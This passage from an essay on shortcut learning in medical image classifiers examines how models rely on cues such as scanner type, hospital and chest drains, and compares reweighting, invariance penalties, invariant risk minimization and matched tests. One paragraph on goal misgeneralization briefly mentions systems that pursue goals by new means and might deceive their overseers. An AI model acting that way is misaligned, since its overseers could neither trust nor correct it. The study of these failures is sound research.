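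This weighting reduces precision. Fifty ill patients on the fixed scanner now count as 125, so any peculiarities or wrong labels among them count more too. The 250 ill patients give only about as much precision as 160 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The method also needs some patients in every row of the table, because no weight could make up for having, for example, no ill patients on the fixed scanner.

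Reweighting can also fail when one feature of the image depends on both the disease and the cue, as the apparent size of the heart depends on both the heart and the view. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same weights, P(*y*) / P(*y* | *z*) for a cue *z*, and considers an input with two features, one equal to *y* − *z* plus noise and the other to *y* + *z* plus noise. In the weighted data, *z* alone does not predict *y*, but a model can still learn to rely on these features, and their relation to *y* changes when the link between *y* and *z* does. At a new site, the model may then do worse than if it had predicted the base rate for every input.

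Adding the two features cancels *z* and leaves a usable signal. More generally, Puli and colleagues have the model summarise its input so that, in the weighted data, the cue adds no information about the answer beyond what is in the summary. They prove that a predictor based on such a summary never does worse than the base rate alone if only the link between the cue and the answer changes.

### Penalising dependence on the cue

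Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective instead. For a model that infers a disease from an image the disease has affected, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort each batch of training cases by disease and by scanner.
2. Among the ill, compare the distribution of the model's scores on the two machines. Do the same among the healthy.
3. Express each difference as a number. Veitch and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function from a chosen family can reveal. With a rich enough family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.
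4. Minimise the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the two differences, where a larger λ enforces invariance more strictly.

In the imaginary hospital, the blind model assigns a 57.1% probability of illness to four-fifths of the ill patients on each machine and 7.7% to the rest, so its penalty is zero. The model that uses the scanner assigns ill patients 72.7% or 14.3% at the bedside but 30.8% or 2.7% on the fixed machine, so its penalty is above zero.

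Sorting patients by disease before comparing their scores is essential here. The blind model flags 44% of all bedside patients and 26% of the others only because more of the bedside patients are ill, so a penalty on that difference would push the model to misread the lungs. However, if the input causes the answer, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, comparing all the scores without sorting may be correct. Using the wrong version can backfire, as in one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments with product reviews, where it made models more sensitive to the altered words.

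Makar and colleagues combine the two methods. Once the weights have removed the link between disease and scanner, the penalty can compare the scanners directly. The penalty also makes the weighted estimates less noisy.

### Learning from several hospitals at once

Sometimes nobody has recorded the cue, or even thought of it. The method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the training data be sorted by the environment it came from. Suppose that cows stand in green pastures in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's. Pooling the photographs would hide this variation in the link between cows and grass. The method looks for a representation of the data that lets one classifier be the best possible in every environment.

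Finding such a representation exactly is very hard, so in practice the method minimises

Σ*ₑ* [ *Rᵉ*(Φ) + λ × ‖∇*w* *Rᵉ*(*w* · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1

In this practical version, Φ is the whole predictor, *Rᵉ* is its error in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how quickly that error would change with a small change in the output's scale. If a different scale would reduce the error in some environment, the predictor is not the best one there and receives a penalty.

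The paper illustrates the idea with three variables, where *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂. The noise in *X*₁ and *Y* has variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best linear prediction of *Y* from both variables gives *X*₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second. The best prediction from *X*₁ alone gives *X*₁ a weight of 1 in both. The invariant solution therefore uses *X*₁ and drops *X*₂, even though *X*₂ is the better predictor in both environments.

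This raises two problems for X-rays. First, if every training hospital uses its portable scanner on the sickest patients at similar rates, the scanner's relation to pneumonia looks stable and the method provides no reason to drop it. Second, the lung finding is an effect of the disease, as *X*₂ is of *Y*, and the probability of pneumonia given the finding rises from 57.1% to 80% if half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia instead of a quarter. Strictly speaking, P(*Y* | finding) is therefore unstable too, and a rule allowing only stable cues would exclude the best evidence in the image.

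The rate of the finding among the ill stays the same, and so does its rate among the healthy. This is why the guarantees of Veitch, Makar and Puli and their colleagues all assume that the overall base rate is unchanged. That weakens the opening argument for this view, because a hospital that hasn't checked its base rates doesn't know whether the assumption holds. The blind model does let the hospital check a single rate for all its patients instead of one for each scanner.

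### Tests on medical images

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran an early test in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020). They skewed a training set so that heart failure was more common among patients aged 63 and over. Ordinary training on this set gave an AUC of 0.66 on patients without the skew. They then trained a network to recognise pneumonia on unskewed data and retrained only its last layer on the skewed heart-failure data. The AUC rose to 0.84. The study was small, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92.

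Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods on larger collections. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the unwanted cue. The other was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with simulated noise as the cue. They selected the training images so that the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. The table gives the AUC on the ordinary test images and on a set in which the link was reversed.

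| | Chest, ordinary | Chest, reversed | Eye, ordinary | Eye, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Rebalancing shows the model the rare combinations more often, which has the same purpose as weighting them. The other two methods split the model's internal representation into a part for the diagnosis and a part for the cue, and penalise dependence between them. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement, but on the eye scans, adding distance correlation improved the result considerably. Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, but Veitch and colleagues use it differently, to compare scores, so these results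 don't count directly against their method.

These are good results against a single known cue, but none of the test sets for the two medical tasks contained the strong link from training, so the study could not measure how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring a cue that still holds. The study also did not test scanners as cues, and Müller and Berens warn that a model prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another. They defend the 95% figure by pointing to a widely used COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive images came from one source, which would leave few exceptions to use for rebalancing.

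### The price of the guarantee

The main objection to this view is that using only stable cues discards true information. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiment, the restricted model achieved a steady 0.45, whereas the full model achieved 0.85 on ordinary problems. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor may have to leave out part of the input even when that part is useful in every population. Jabbour and colleagues, who set out to stop models from using age, concede that age can be informative where its link to a disease holds across populations, as it generally does for pneumonia.

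Someone therefore has to decide which cues to remove, and can't do so from the data alone. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. In the asthma case, that knowledge would have been a reason to record more information. Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that if the records had shown which patients went to intensive care, a model could have accounted for this and used asthma in a way that did not depend on the admission policy.

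Defenders of the view accept the loss of accuracy in exchange for a guarantee about the worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that stable models limit the damage in the worst environment, while unstable ones can do better on average. The same is true in the imaginary hospitals. If nine out of ten follow the training pattern and the tenth reverses it, the model that uses the scanner averages 83.5% accuracy, against 80% for the blind model. But in the tenth hospital the scanner model's accuracy is 70%, and perhaps nobody there will notice. With half the patients on each machine and 25% ill overall, the two models are equally accurate when pneumonia affects 30% of bedside patients and 20% of the others. A developer who is confident that the gap will stay wider than that has little reason to give up accuracy for the guarantee.

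### Relearning the cue on arrival

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes a way to use both stable and unstable features. The model keeps the two apart. At a new site, it first makes predictions from the stable features alone, then uses those predictions as provisional labels to relearn how the unstable features relate to the answer there. The method corrects for how often these labels are wrong. The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled data, this yields the best possible classifier for the new site, even if the stable predictions are only slightly better than chance. The main condition is that the two kinds of feature are independent once the answer is known.

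The imaginary hospitals show why this can work. The lung finding appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so in a group where a share *p* is ill, it appears in a share 0.2 + 0.6*p* of the images. In the training hospital, it appears in 26% of the images from the fixed scanner, which gives *p* = 10%. In the hospital with no bedside scanner, it appears in 35%, which gives *p* = 25%. A few hundred X-rays could therefore be enough to show that the model needs correcting, even without any confirmed diagnoses.

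The calculation works only if the finding is equally common among ill patients on every machine and in every hospital, which may not be true of pneumonia. The sickest patients are the most likely to have a bedside scan, and their lungs may also show the disease more clearly. The finding could therefore become more common because patients are more severely ill rather than because more of them have pneumonia.

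## The view that the task decides

Supporters of the third view hold that a cue's legitimacy depends on the question people built the system to answer. It does not depend on the statistical properties used in the first two views, which are whether the cue is informative and whether it stays informative elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart slightly different colours, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. Smell was a reliable guide and would have worked in any maze with the same paints. It was a problem only because the experimenters wanted to learn about colour vision.

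If a hospital asks a model how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, given everything known, then which scanner took the chest X-ray is good evidence. The scanner has no bearing on the answer if the hospital instead asks what the image shows, because a shadow on the lung is the same whichever machine recorded it.

Suppose two patients, one from each scanner, both have the lung finding. Their correct risk estimates are 72.7% and 30.8%. The correct description of both images is that the finding is present and multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. A model that outputs 72.7% and 30.8% is therefore right if the hospital wanted risk estimates, but not if it wanted a reading of the lungs.

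A method from Kina and Petersen can turn the risk estimates into scores that depend only on the lungs. It applies prior correction to each scanner's patients separately, using the same reference base rate for both groups. With a reference rate of 25%, both 72.7% and 30.8% become 57.1%, the blind model's score. With a different reference rate, the two patients' scores would change but still be equal.

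Good's theorem shows that free evidence helps someone answer a question they have already chosen, but it can't determine which of these outputs the hospital should want.

### The chest drain

Hospitals can change how they use their scanners, so it is hard to tell whether the problem with the scanner cue is that it is unstable or something else. Chest drains are a clearer example because they are a more stable cue. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a visible drain on an X-ray predicts the label "pneumothorax" almost anywhere. The drain is also often easier to see than the collapse itself.

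Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. The team then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% had drains. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The cases without a drain are more dangerous because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

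A program that only detected chest drains would find 80% of the collapsed lungs in that test set. It would do about as well at any other hospital with the same treatment habits, but it would miss every patient with a collapsed lung and no drain. Zech and colleagues wrote in 2018 that models that exploit common medical practices, such as the use of chest drains and portable scanners, may generalise well and still have limited clinical use.

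Figures in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) count against the idea that detectors do worse on collapses without a drain simply because these are smaller and harder to see. Among the one-sided cases collected at a Munich hospital, about 40% measured less than a centimetre, whether or not a drain was present. Yet an early version of the detector had an AUC of 0.767 on the drained cases and 0.601 on the others. The weakness is not inevitable, since Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* that a comprehensively trained network, with an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, held up in several clinically important subgroups.

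The Munich study also shows why a hospital might want such a detector. A radiologist needs a minute or two to read one of these X-rays, but the report on a patient with a pneumothorax took an hour and a half on average, mostly because of the queue. Software could move urgent images to the front. For that task, a drain should lower an image's score, because it shows that treatment has begun and the image can probably wait. If the task is instead to estimate whether the patient has a pneumothorax, the drain should raise the score.

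Defenders of the second view can reply that the drain is an unstable cue after all. In an emergency department, most patients with a collapsed lung have not had treatment yet, so the absence of a drain is much weaker evidence against a collapsed lung there than it was in the training data. This is correct, but the task determines which population the cue has to be stable in. Someone has to know that the detector is for undiagnosed patients before they would think to test it on them. Testing it on all the X-rays from ten more hospitals might have revealed nothing wrong.

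### Four reasons for rejecting a cue

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) argues that researchers who call a cue "spurious" are often appealing to the task without saying so. Bell and Wang listed the reasons that 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts gave for using the term, then applied the list to 222 more. Only 12 of the 287 papers relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Most gave one or more of four other reasons. The last column of the table applies each of these four to the example of a chest drain used as a cue by software meant to find untreated patients.

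| Reason | Papers | A model should use only correlations that | Is the drain acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold on unseen data | Yes, if the new data include as many treated patients as before |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | are relevant to the task | No, because it shows the treatment and not the lung |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | are not socially or ethically harmful | No, because the software would miss emergencies |
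| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use for the same task | Unclear, because a radiologist would notice it but would also look for the collapse |

Relying on the drain can also make a detector work better for some groups of patients than for others. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently on men and women, who have drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the images so that drains were equally common, the difference was no longer significant.

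All four reasons count against relying on the metal token that Zech and colleagues' model used to recognise a hospital. Only some of them count against relying on words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in software that detects abusive posts. People post a great deal of abuse about minorities, so these words do predict abuse, and Bell and Wang describe the relation as true and stable. A filter that relies on them therefore passes the test of generalizability. But it does harm by removing innocuous posts in which people describe themselves, a mistake that a human moderator who read the whole post would not make.

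Bell and Wang argue that each reason is incomplete until someone states what the model is for. Researchers who demand generalizability rarely say which populations they mean, and no correlation would hold in every conceivable one. Relevance depends on the labels available. In one photograph from a well-known collection, a person holding a fish counts as irrelevant background only because the label, "tench", names the species of the fish. Resemblance to human judgment is a doubtful standard for medical software meant to outperform doctors. Harm depends on which outcomes people want to avoid.

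The survey therefore supports the third view only indirectly. It records how researchers justify their judgments in print, and their frequent appeals to purpose don't prove that purpose is the right standard. The percentages also depend on how Bell and Wang interpreted papers whose reasons were often vague.

### Three different faults

If a model's behaviour does not match its task, something went wrong between the designers' wishes and the finished system. Shah and colleagues distinguish three things that ought to agree: what the designers wanted, the objective they used in training, and the objective that best describes what the model does. A gap between the first two is a specification failure, and a gap between the last two is goal misgeneralization. A model can also fail because it has lost the ability to do the task.

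One test for specification failure is whether a model that fitted the training objective perfectly would still rely on the cue. In the imaginary hospital it would, because using the scanner as a cue lowers the training error. If the designers wanted the model to read the lungs, they chose the wrong objective. With drains, the fault is partly in the labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that public chest X-ray data include positive labels on images taken after treatment. A model trained on them gets the same credit for flagging a drained lung as for flagging an emergency.

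Goal misgeneralization requires training data that fit two aims equally well. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position both fit these pictures perfectly. The network learned position, and failed when the researchers moved the shapes. Most people would say shape was the intended solution, but the training pictures did not favour it over position.

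The scanner model doesn't quite fit the description of goal misgeneralization, because the strategies it could have learned perform differently on the data. In the imaginary hospital, ranking patients by scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.70, ranking them by the lung finding alone gives 0.80, and using both does best, at 0.86. It would be goal misgeneralization if every ill patient had been on the bedside scanner and every healthy one on the fixed scanner, because recognising the machine and recognising the disease would then have produced the same perfect score.

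Shah and colleagues classify Zech's pneumonia model as goal misgeneralization, with "detect hospital" as the aim it learned. That seems too strong, because the model still had an AUC of 0.815 at a third hospital, where recognising the hospital could not have helped it rank the patients. The training objective also rewarded using both the hospital and the lungs, which suggests a specification failure if the designers wanted the model to use only the lungs.

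A model can also fail through plain incompetence. At Mount Sinai, X-rays from the emergency department were stored with black and white reversed. A model that had seen only ordinary X-rays might give these images meaningless scores, but nobody would say it was pursuing the wrong aim. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Shah and colleagues provisionally propose counting a model as capable of a task if a small amount of tuning makes it perform the task well.

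Kina and Petersen's experiment with drains comes close to running this test. They trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. On a test set of collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them, its AUC was 0.23. An incompetent model would score about 0.5, so this one was consistently following the drain. They then rescaled its scores to give the drained and undrained groups the same base rate. The AUC rose to 0.73 without retraining, so the network had already learned to detect signs of the collapse. However, the test set had only 100 images, and the rescaling requires knowing which images contain a drain. An AUC of 0.73 is also consistent with some incompetence.

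The three faults need different remedies. For goal misgeneralization, designers can add cases that separate the two aims, such as ill patients on the fixed scanner. For a specification failure, they have to change the labels, the weights or the objective, because more data from the same hospital would only help the model estimate the scanner's base rates more precisely. Incompetence requires better training or better images.

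### Whether a classifier can be misaligned

Shah and colleagues' definition lets us call an X-ray classifier misaligned even though it wants nothing. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires to reach it. Ordinary usage is similar, since a car's wheels can be out of alignment without having aims.

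In this sense the word fits the drain detector. Shah and colleagues worry more about goal misgeneralization than about random failure because a system that competently does the wrong thing can cause more damage than one that breaks down. An AUC of 0.23 is a small example of that. But the word also has associations that do not fit. In the cases that alarm alignment researchers most, a system pursues its goal by new means when circumstances change, and might deceive the people overseeing it. A classifier only assigns a score to each image, and it would not switch to new means of finding drains if someone removed them from the images.

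"Misaligned" also describes a relation between a model and a purpose, so the same network can be aligned for one use and misaligned for another. A hospital administrator who wants to forecast how many beds pneumonia patients will need can use the scanner model as it is, but a radiologist who wants a second opinion on the lungs should not. A model therefore can't be certified as aligned for every use, just as a thermometer made for baths can't be certified for ovens.

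### Putting the intention in writing

The obvious objection to the third view is that intentions are often vague, and people tend to make them precise only after something has gone wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems. If designers could have written down exactly what a collapsed lung looks like, they would not have needed machine learning. A radiologist found the drain problem only by looking through a finished model's errors. Classifying faults also depends on knowing what people meant. Shah and colleagues could not classify one of their own examples, a language model that gave advice on shoplifting, because they were unsure how the people who rated its training answers would have scored that advice. If designers can always say afterwards that they did not have a cue in mind,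 the view can explain any failure without helping to predict it.

Its supporters reply that a statement of the task only has to specify what the output means, who will use it and for which patients, not how to solve the task. Someone can write this before training begins, for example, "Find collapsed lungs in adults who have not yet been treated, so that a radiologist can read their X-rays first." The writer doesn't have to suspect that a network might rely on drains, because naming untreated patients already implies a test on them. On that test, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' model would have scored 0.77 instead of 0.87.

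Some developers already work this way. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) set out to flag only the moderate and large cases that might be emergencies, and had radiologists label 13,292 images for this purpose. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains, noting that drains were present in about half the pneumothorax images of an earlier study and could have misled that study's algorithm.

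American rules require part of such a statement. According to a copy of the rules published by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, the labelling of triage software must describe the intended patients and users, and situations in which the device may fail. The effect of this requirement depends on the wording. A form published by the FDA, the American regulator, describes the software qXR-PTX-PE as analysing adult chest X-rays for suspected "pleural effusion and/or pneumothorax". That phrase covers both treated and untreated patients, so software that detects chest drains could satisfy it.

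A statement also needs tests that follow from it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate a system separately on each relevant subset of its target population, which requires records that identify the subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call listing and labelling subgroups in advance *schema completion*. Using it, they found that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0% of subtle ones. They also point out that a list protects only against the problems its author thought of, that labelling every subgroup may be impossible, and that a new treatment can leave marks on images that no existing list includes.

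Designers can also build the intention into the training data. Rueckel and colleagues had annotators outline the collapsed area on X-rays, so the data showed where the disease was as well as whether it was present. The early version of their detector had outlines for 47% of its positive training cases, and the final version had them for all. The AUC on undrained cases rose from 0.601 to 0.831, and the gap between drained and undrained cases shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, because the final version also learned from additional hospitals, including a small share of images from the one where the team tested it.

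The label "pneumonia detector" doesn't specify whether the model should report the evidence from the lung finding or the patient's probability of having pneumonia. A written statement of the task would have to specify this. A hospital that wants both can ask for two outputs. For a bedside patient with the lung finding, the software would report that the finding is present and raises the odds of pneumonia fourfold, and separately that 72.7% of such patients at this hospital have the disease.

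## Does the model add the cue to the image, or use it instead?

The principle of total evidence supports using the scanner and the lungs together, but not relying on the scanner and ignoring the lungs, because that also discards evidence, usually the better part of it. So before applying the first view to a real model, we have to find out whether the model added the cue to the direct evidence or replaced the evidence with it.

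Comparing patients who share the cue helps show whether the model also uses the rest of the image. Among patients X-rayed on the same machine, for example, knowing the machine doesn't help predict who is ill, so a model that recognises only the machine has an AUC of 0.5. Overall accuracy can't settle the question, because a strong cue produces good scores by itself.

### What the pneumonia model had learned

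The 2018 pneumonia model's scores within each hospital suggest that it didn't simply use the hospital instead of the image, although Shah and colleagues' description of it, "detect hospital", suggests that it did. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on Mount Sinai's images, on the NIH's, and on both. The table gives each neural network's AUC on new patients, with the last row showing a rule that ranks patients by hospital alone.

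| Trained on | Both hospitals together | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| (Hospital alone) | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their patients together, but no more than 0.805 within either. To see why, think of the AUC as the share of ill–healthy pairs that a model ranks correctly. Because pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai, the ill patient came from there and the healthy one from the NIH in about 73% of the pairs, and a model that recognises the hospital can get all of these right. Both patients came from Mount Sinai in about 18% of pairs and from the NIH in 7%. In the last 2%, the hospital points the wrong way. A model that sorts by hospital first, and then ranks patients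 within each hospital as well as this one did, would score

0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93

This matches the network's actual score, so its lead over the single-hospital networks came from telling the hospitals apart, not from reading lungs better. But it used the hospital cue in addition to the rest of the image, since within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there.

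The scores within a hospital may still reflect other cues. A separate network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient portable scans from its emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The study does not report the pneumonia networks' AUC within each department, so some of the 0.805 may come from recognising the department.

Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the cue by assembling five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each system varied.

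| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the two training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana, so it must have used the hospital as a cue. The figures for the most lopsided collection suggest that it still used the lungs too. In that collection, 99% of the ill patients and 47% of the healthy ones came from Mount Sinai. If the test images had the same mix, then in about 47% of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, both came from Mount Sinai, and the hospital couldn't help tell them apart. To score 0.899 overall, the network had to rank at least 78% of those pairs correctly, even if it made no mistakes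 on any others. That is close to the 0.802 scored by the network trained on Mount Sinai's images alone.

The network's performance could have dropped in Indiana even if it wasn't neglecting the lungs. It may have taken some Indiana images for Mount Sinai's and others for the NIH's, which would raise or lower their predicted chance of pneumonia for no medical reason. It also had at most ten NIH patients with pneumonia to learn from, so it learned what the disease looks like almost entirely from one hospital. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

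### Hip fractures in matched patients

The hip-fracture model of Badgeley and colleagues is a better candidate for a model that uses the cue instead of the image. To find out what its AUC of 0.78 depended on, they tested the same model on different sets of X-rays. They kept the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture and chose a comparison X-ray without one for each. In most versions of the test they used *matching*, which means they chose the most similar patient still available, based on a list of recorded variables. If matching works, those variables no longer distinguish the two groups, and a model that relied on them loses its advantage.

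| Comparison patients matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The team concluded that the model had mostly been predicting fractures from the patient and hospital variables, whose traces it could detect in the image. Consistent with this, the hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the predictions. The image did help a little when the model also had the patient variables.

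Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on an earlier hip-fracture model by William Gale and others, trained on emergency patients in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the comparison patients were random or matched. The test was less demanding because the Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, but with an AUC that high, the model could almost certainly detect fractures in the images.

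The two models differed in ways that probably matter. Gale's team had about twice as many training images as Badgeley's, and 12% of their patients had fractures, compared with 3% of Badgeley's patients in New York. Gale's system cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and then analyzed the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Badgeley's team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. They then fitted a simple classifier to those numbers, with 572 fractures in the training data. This processing may well remove a thin fracture line while preserving the overall look of a scanner's images. Badgeley's model may therefore have used the cues instead of the fracture because it had so little information about the fracture.

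Matching is a limited test because it removes only the cues that somebody recorded. It can also make the task harder for a reader that uses only the image. Staff may mark an order as urgent because the hip looks broken, so a patient with an urgent order and no fracture may have another injury that looks like a fracture on the X-ray.

Even a model that combines the cue and the image perfectly can score lower on a matched set. Matching in the imaginary hospital would keep the 250 ill patients and choose 200 healthy ones from the bedside scanner and 50 from the fixed one. In 68% of pairs, the ill and healthy patients would then share a scanner. If the scanner were such a strong cue that a correct model ranked every bedside patient above every fixed-scanner patient, the model would be right in 80% of the pairs that share a scanner and in half of the rest. Its AUC would be 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 ×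 0.50 = 0.70, even though it read the lungs as well as before. But a model whose overall AUC was only 0.78 can't have been using cues that strong, so this effect probably explains little of the fall to 0.52.

### Why training favours the easy cue

A model may learn a cue because it improves the model's predictions. This was true in both studies, and it is acceptable on the first view. But training can also favour a cue that doesn't improve them.

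Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the intended feature determines the answer completely, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their simplest experiment, the answer *y* is +1 or −1, and each case has 300 features. The intended feature equals *y*. The shortcut is +10 or −10, and its sign matches *y* in 90% of the training cases. The other 298 features are random noise. The team trained a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 cases, and it classified all of them correctly. But it did worse than chance, with accuracy below 40%, on new cases in which the shortcut agreed with *y* only 10% of the time.

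The model relies on the shortcut because standard training leads to solutions with small weights. If *f* is the model's total score for a case, the *margin* is *y* × *f*, which is positive when the model is right. The usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). When some set of weights can classify every training case correctly, training on this loss moves towards the solution that gives every case a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights. Getting a margin of 1 from the intended feature takes a weight of 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, which adds only 0.01 to the sum instead of 1. The shortcut is wrong in about a hundred cases, which the model in effect memorises by giving small weights to many noise features.

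Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut is large, its exceptions are few, and there are enough noise features. This can happen even with more training cases than weights. A scanner's trace is plausibly large in this sense. In a typical X-ray from Zech and colleagues' sample of NIH images, 73% of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, whereas pneumonia may show in one part of one lung.

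*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes a related mechanism. A network learns by adjusting its weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much each adjustment would reduce the error. Once a shortcut fits most of the training cases confidently, the error and gradient from those cases are close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing more from them. Li and colleagues observed this in a model that detects toxic comments. The gradient from the cases that fitted the shortcut quickly vanished, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then also fell as the model fitted them.

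Their remedy is to train a model of what the inputs in each class look like, P(*x* | *y*), and to classify new cases with Bayes' rule. Such a model can't rely on the shortcut alone, because it has to account for the whole input. On tissue images, the method raised accuracy from 95.2% to 98.3% for three hospitals and from 78.3% to 90.8% for a fourth. On toxic comments, accuracy for the worst-performing group of cases rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. In simulations, the method did worse than ordinary training, with or without a shift, once the intended feature became noisier. Signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are often ambiguous, so it is hard to predict whether the method would help there.

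Both papers weaken the defence that a model relies on a cue only because the cue is informative. The model may have used the cue instead of better, direct evidence that was available in the image.

### Hiding the lungs

Matching requires a record of the cue, but another kind of test requires only knowing where in the image the disease should be visible. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, and then blacked out parts of the test images. When they hid the lungs, a network trained on whole X-rays still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86. When they hid everything except the lungs, its AUC was 0.47. They also showed a radiology resident images with the lungs hidden. He found two of the 35 conditions present, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

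The AUC of 0.86 shows that the network could use information from outside the lungs, but a network that combined both sources would also score well on these images. The 0.47 seems to be stronger evidence that the network ignored the lungs, but the cropping could also explain it. The network had never seen an X-ray cropped to the outline of the lungs, and an exact outline may cut off fluid at the edge. When the team kept a rectangle around the lungs instead, the AUC was 0.91.

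Training a network on images without lungs gives clearer evidence about the data. With the whole rectangle containing the lungs removed, the network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74 at the Spanish hospital, but it scored 0.52 on whole X-rays from the NIH. So the Spanish images contain cues outside the lungs that predicted pneumonia fairly well at that hospital but were almost useless on the NIH images.

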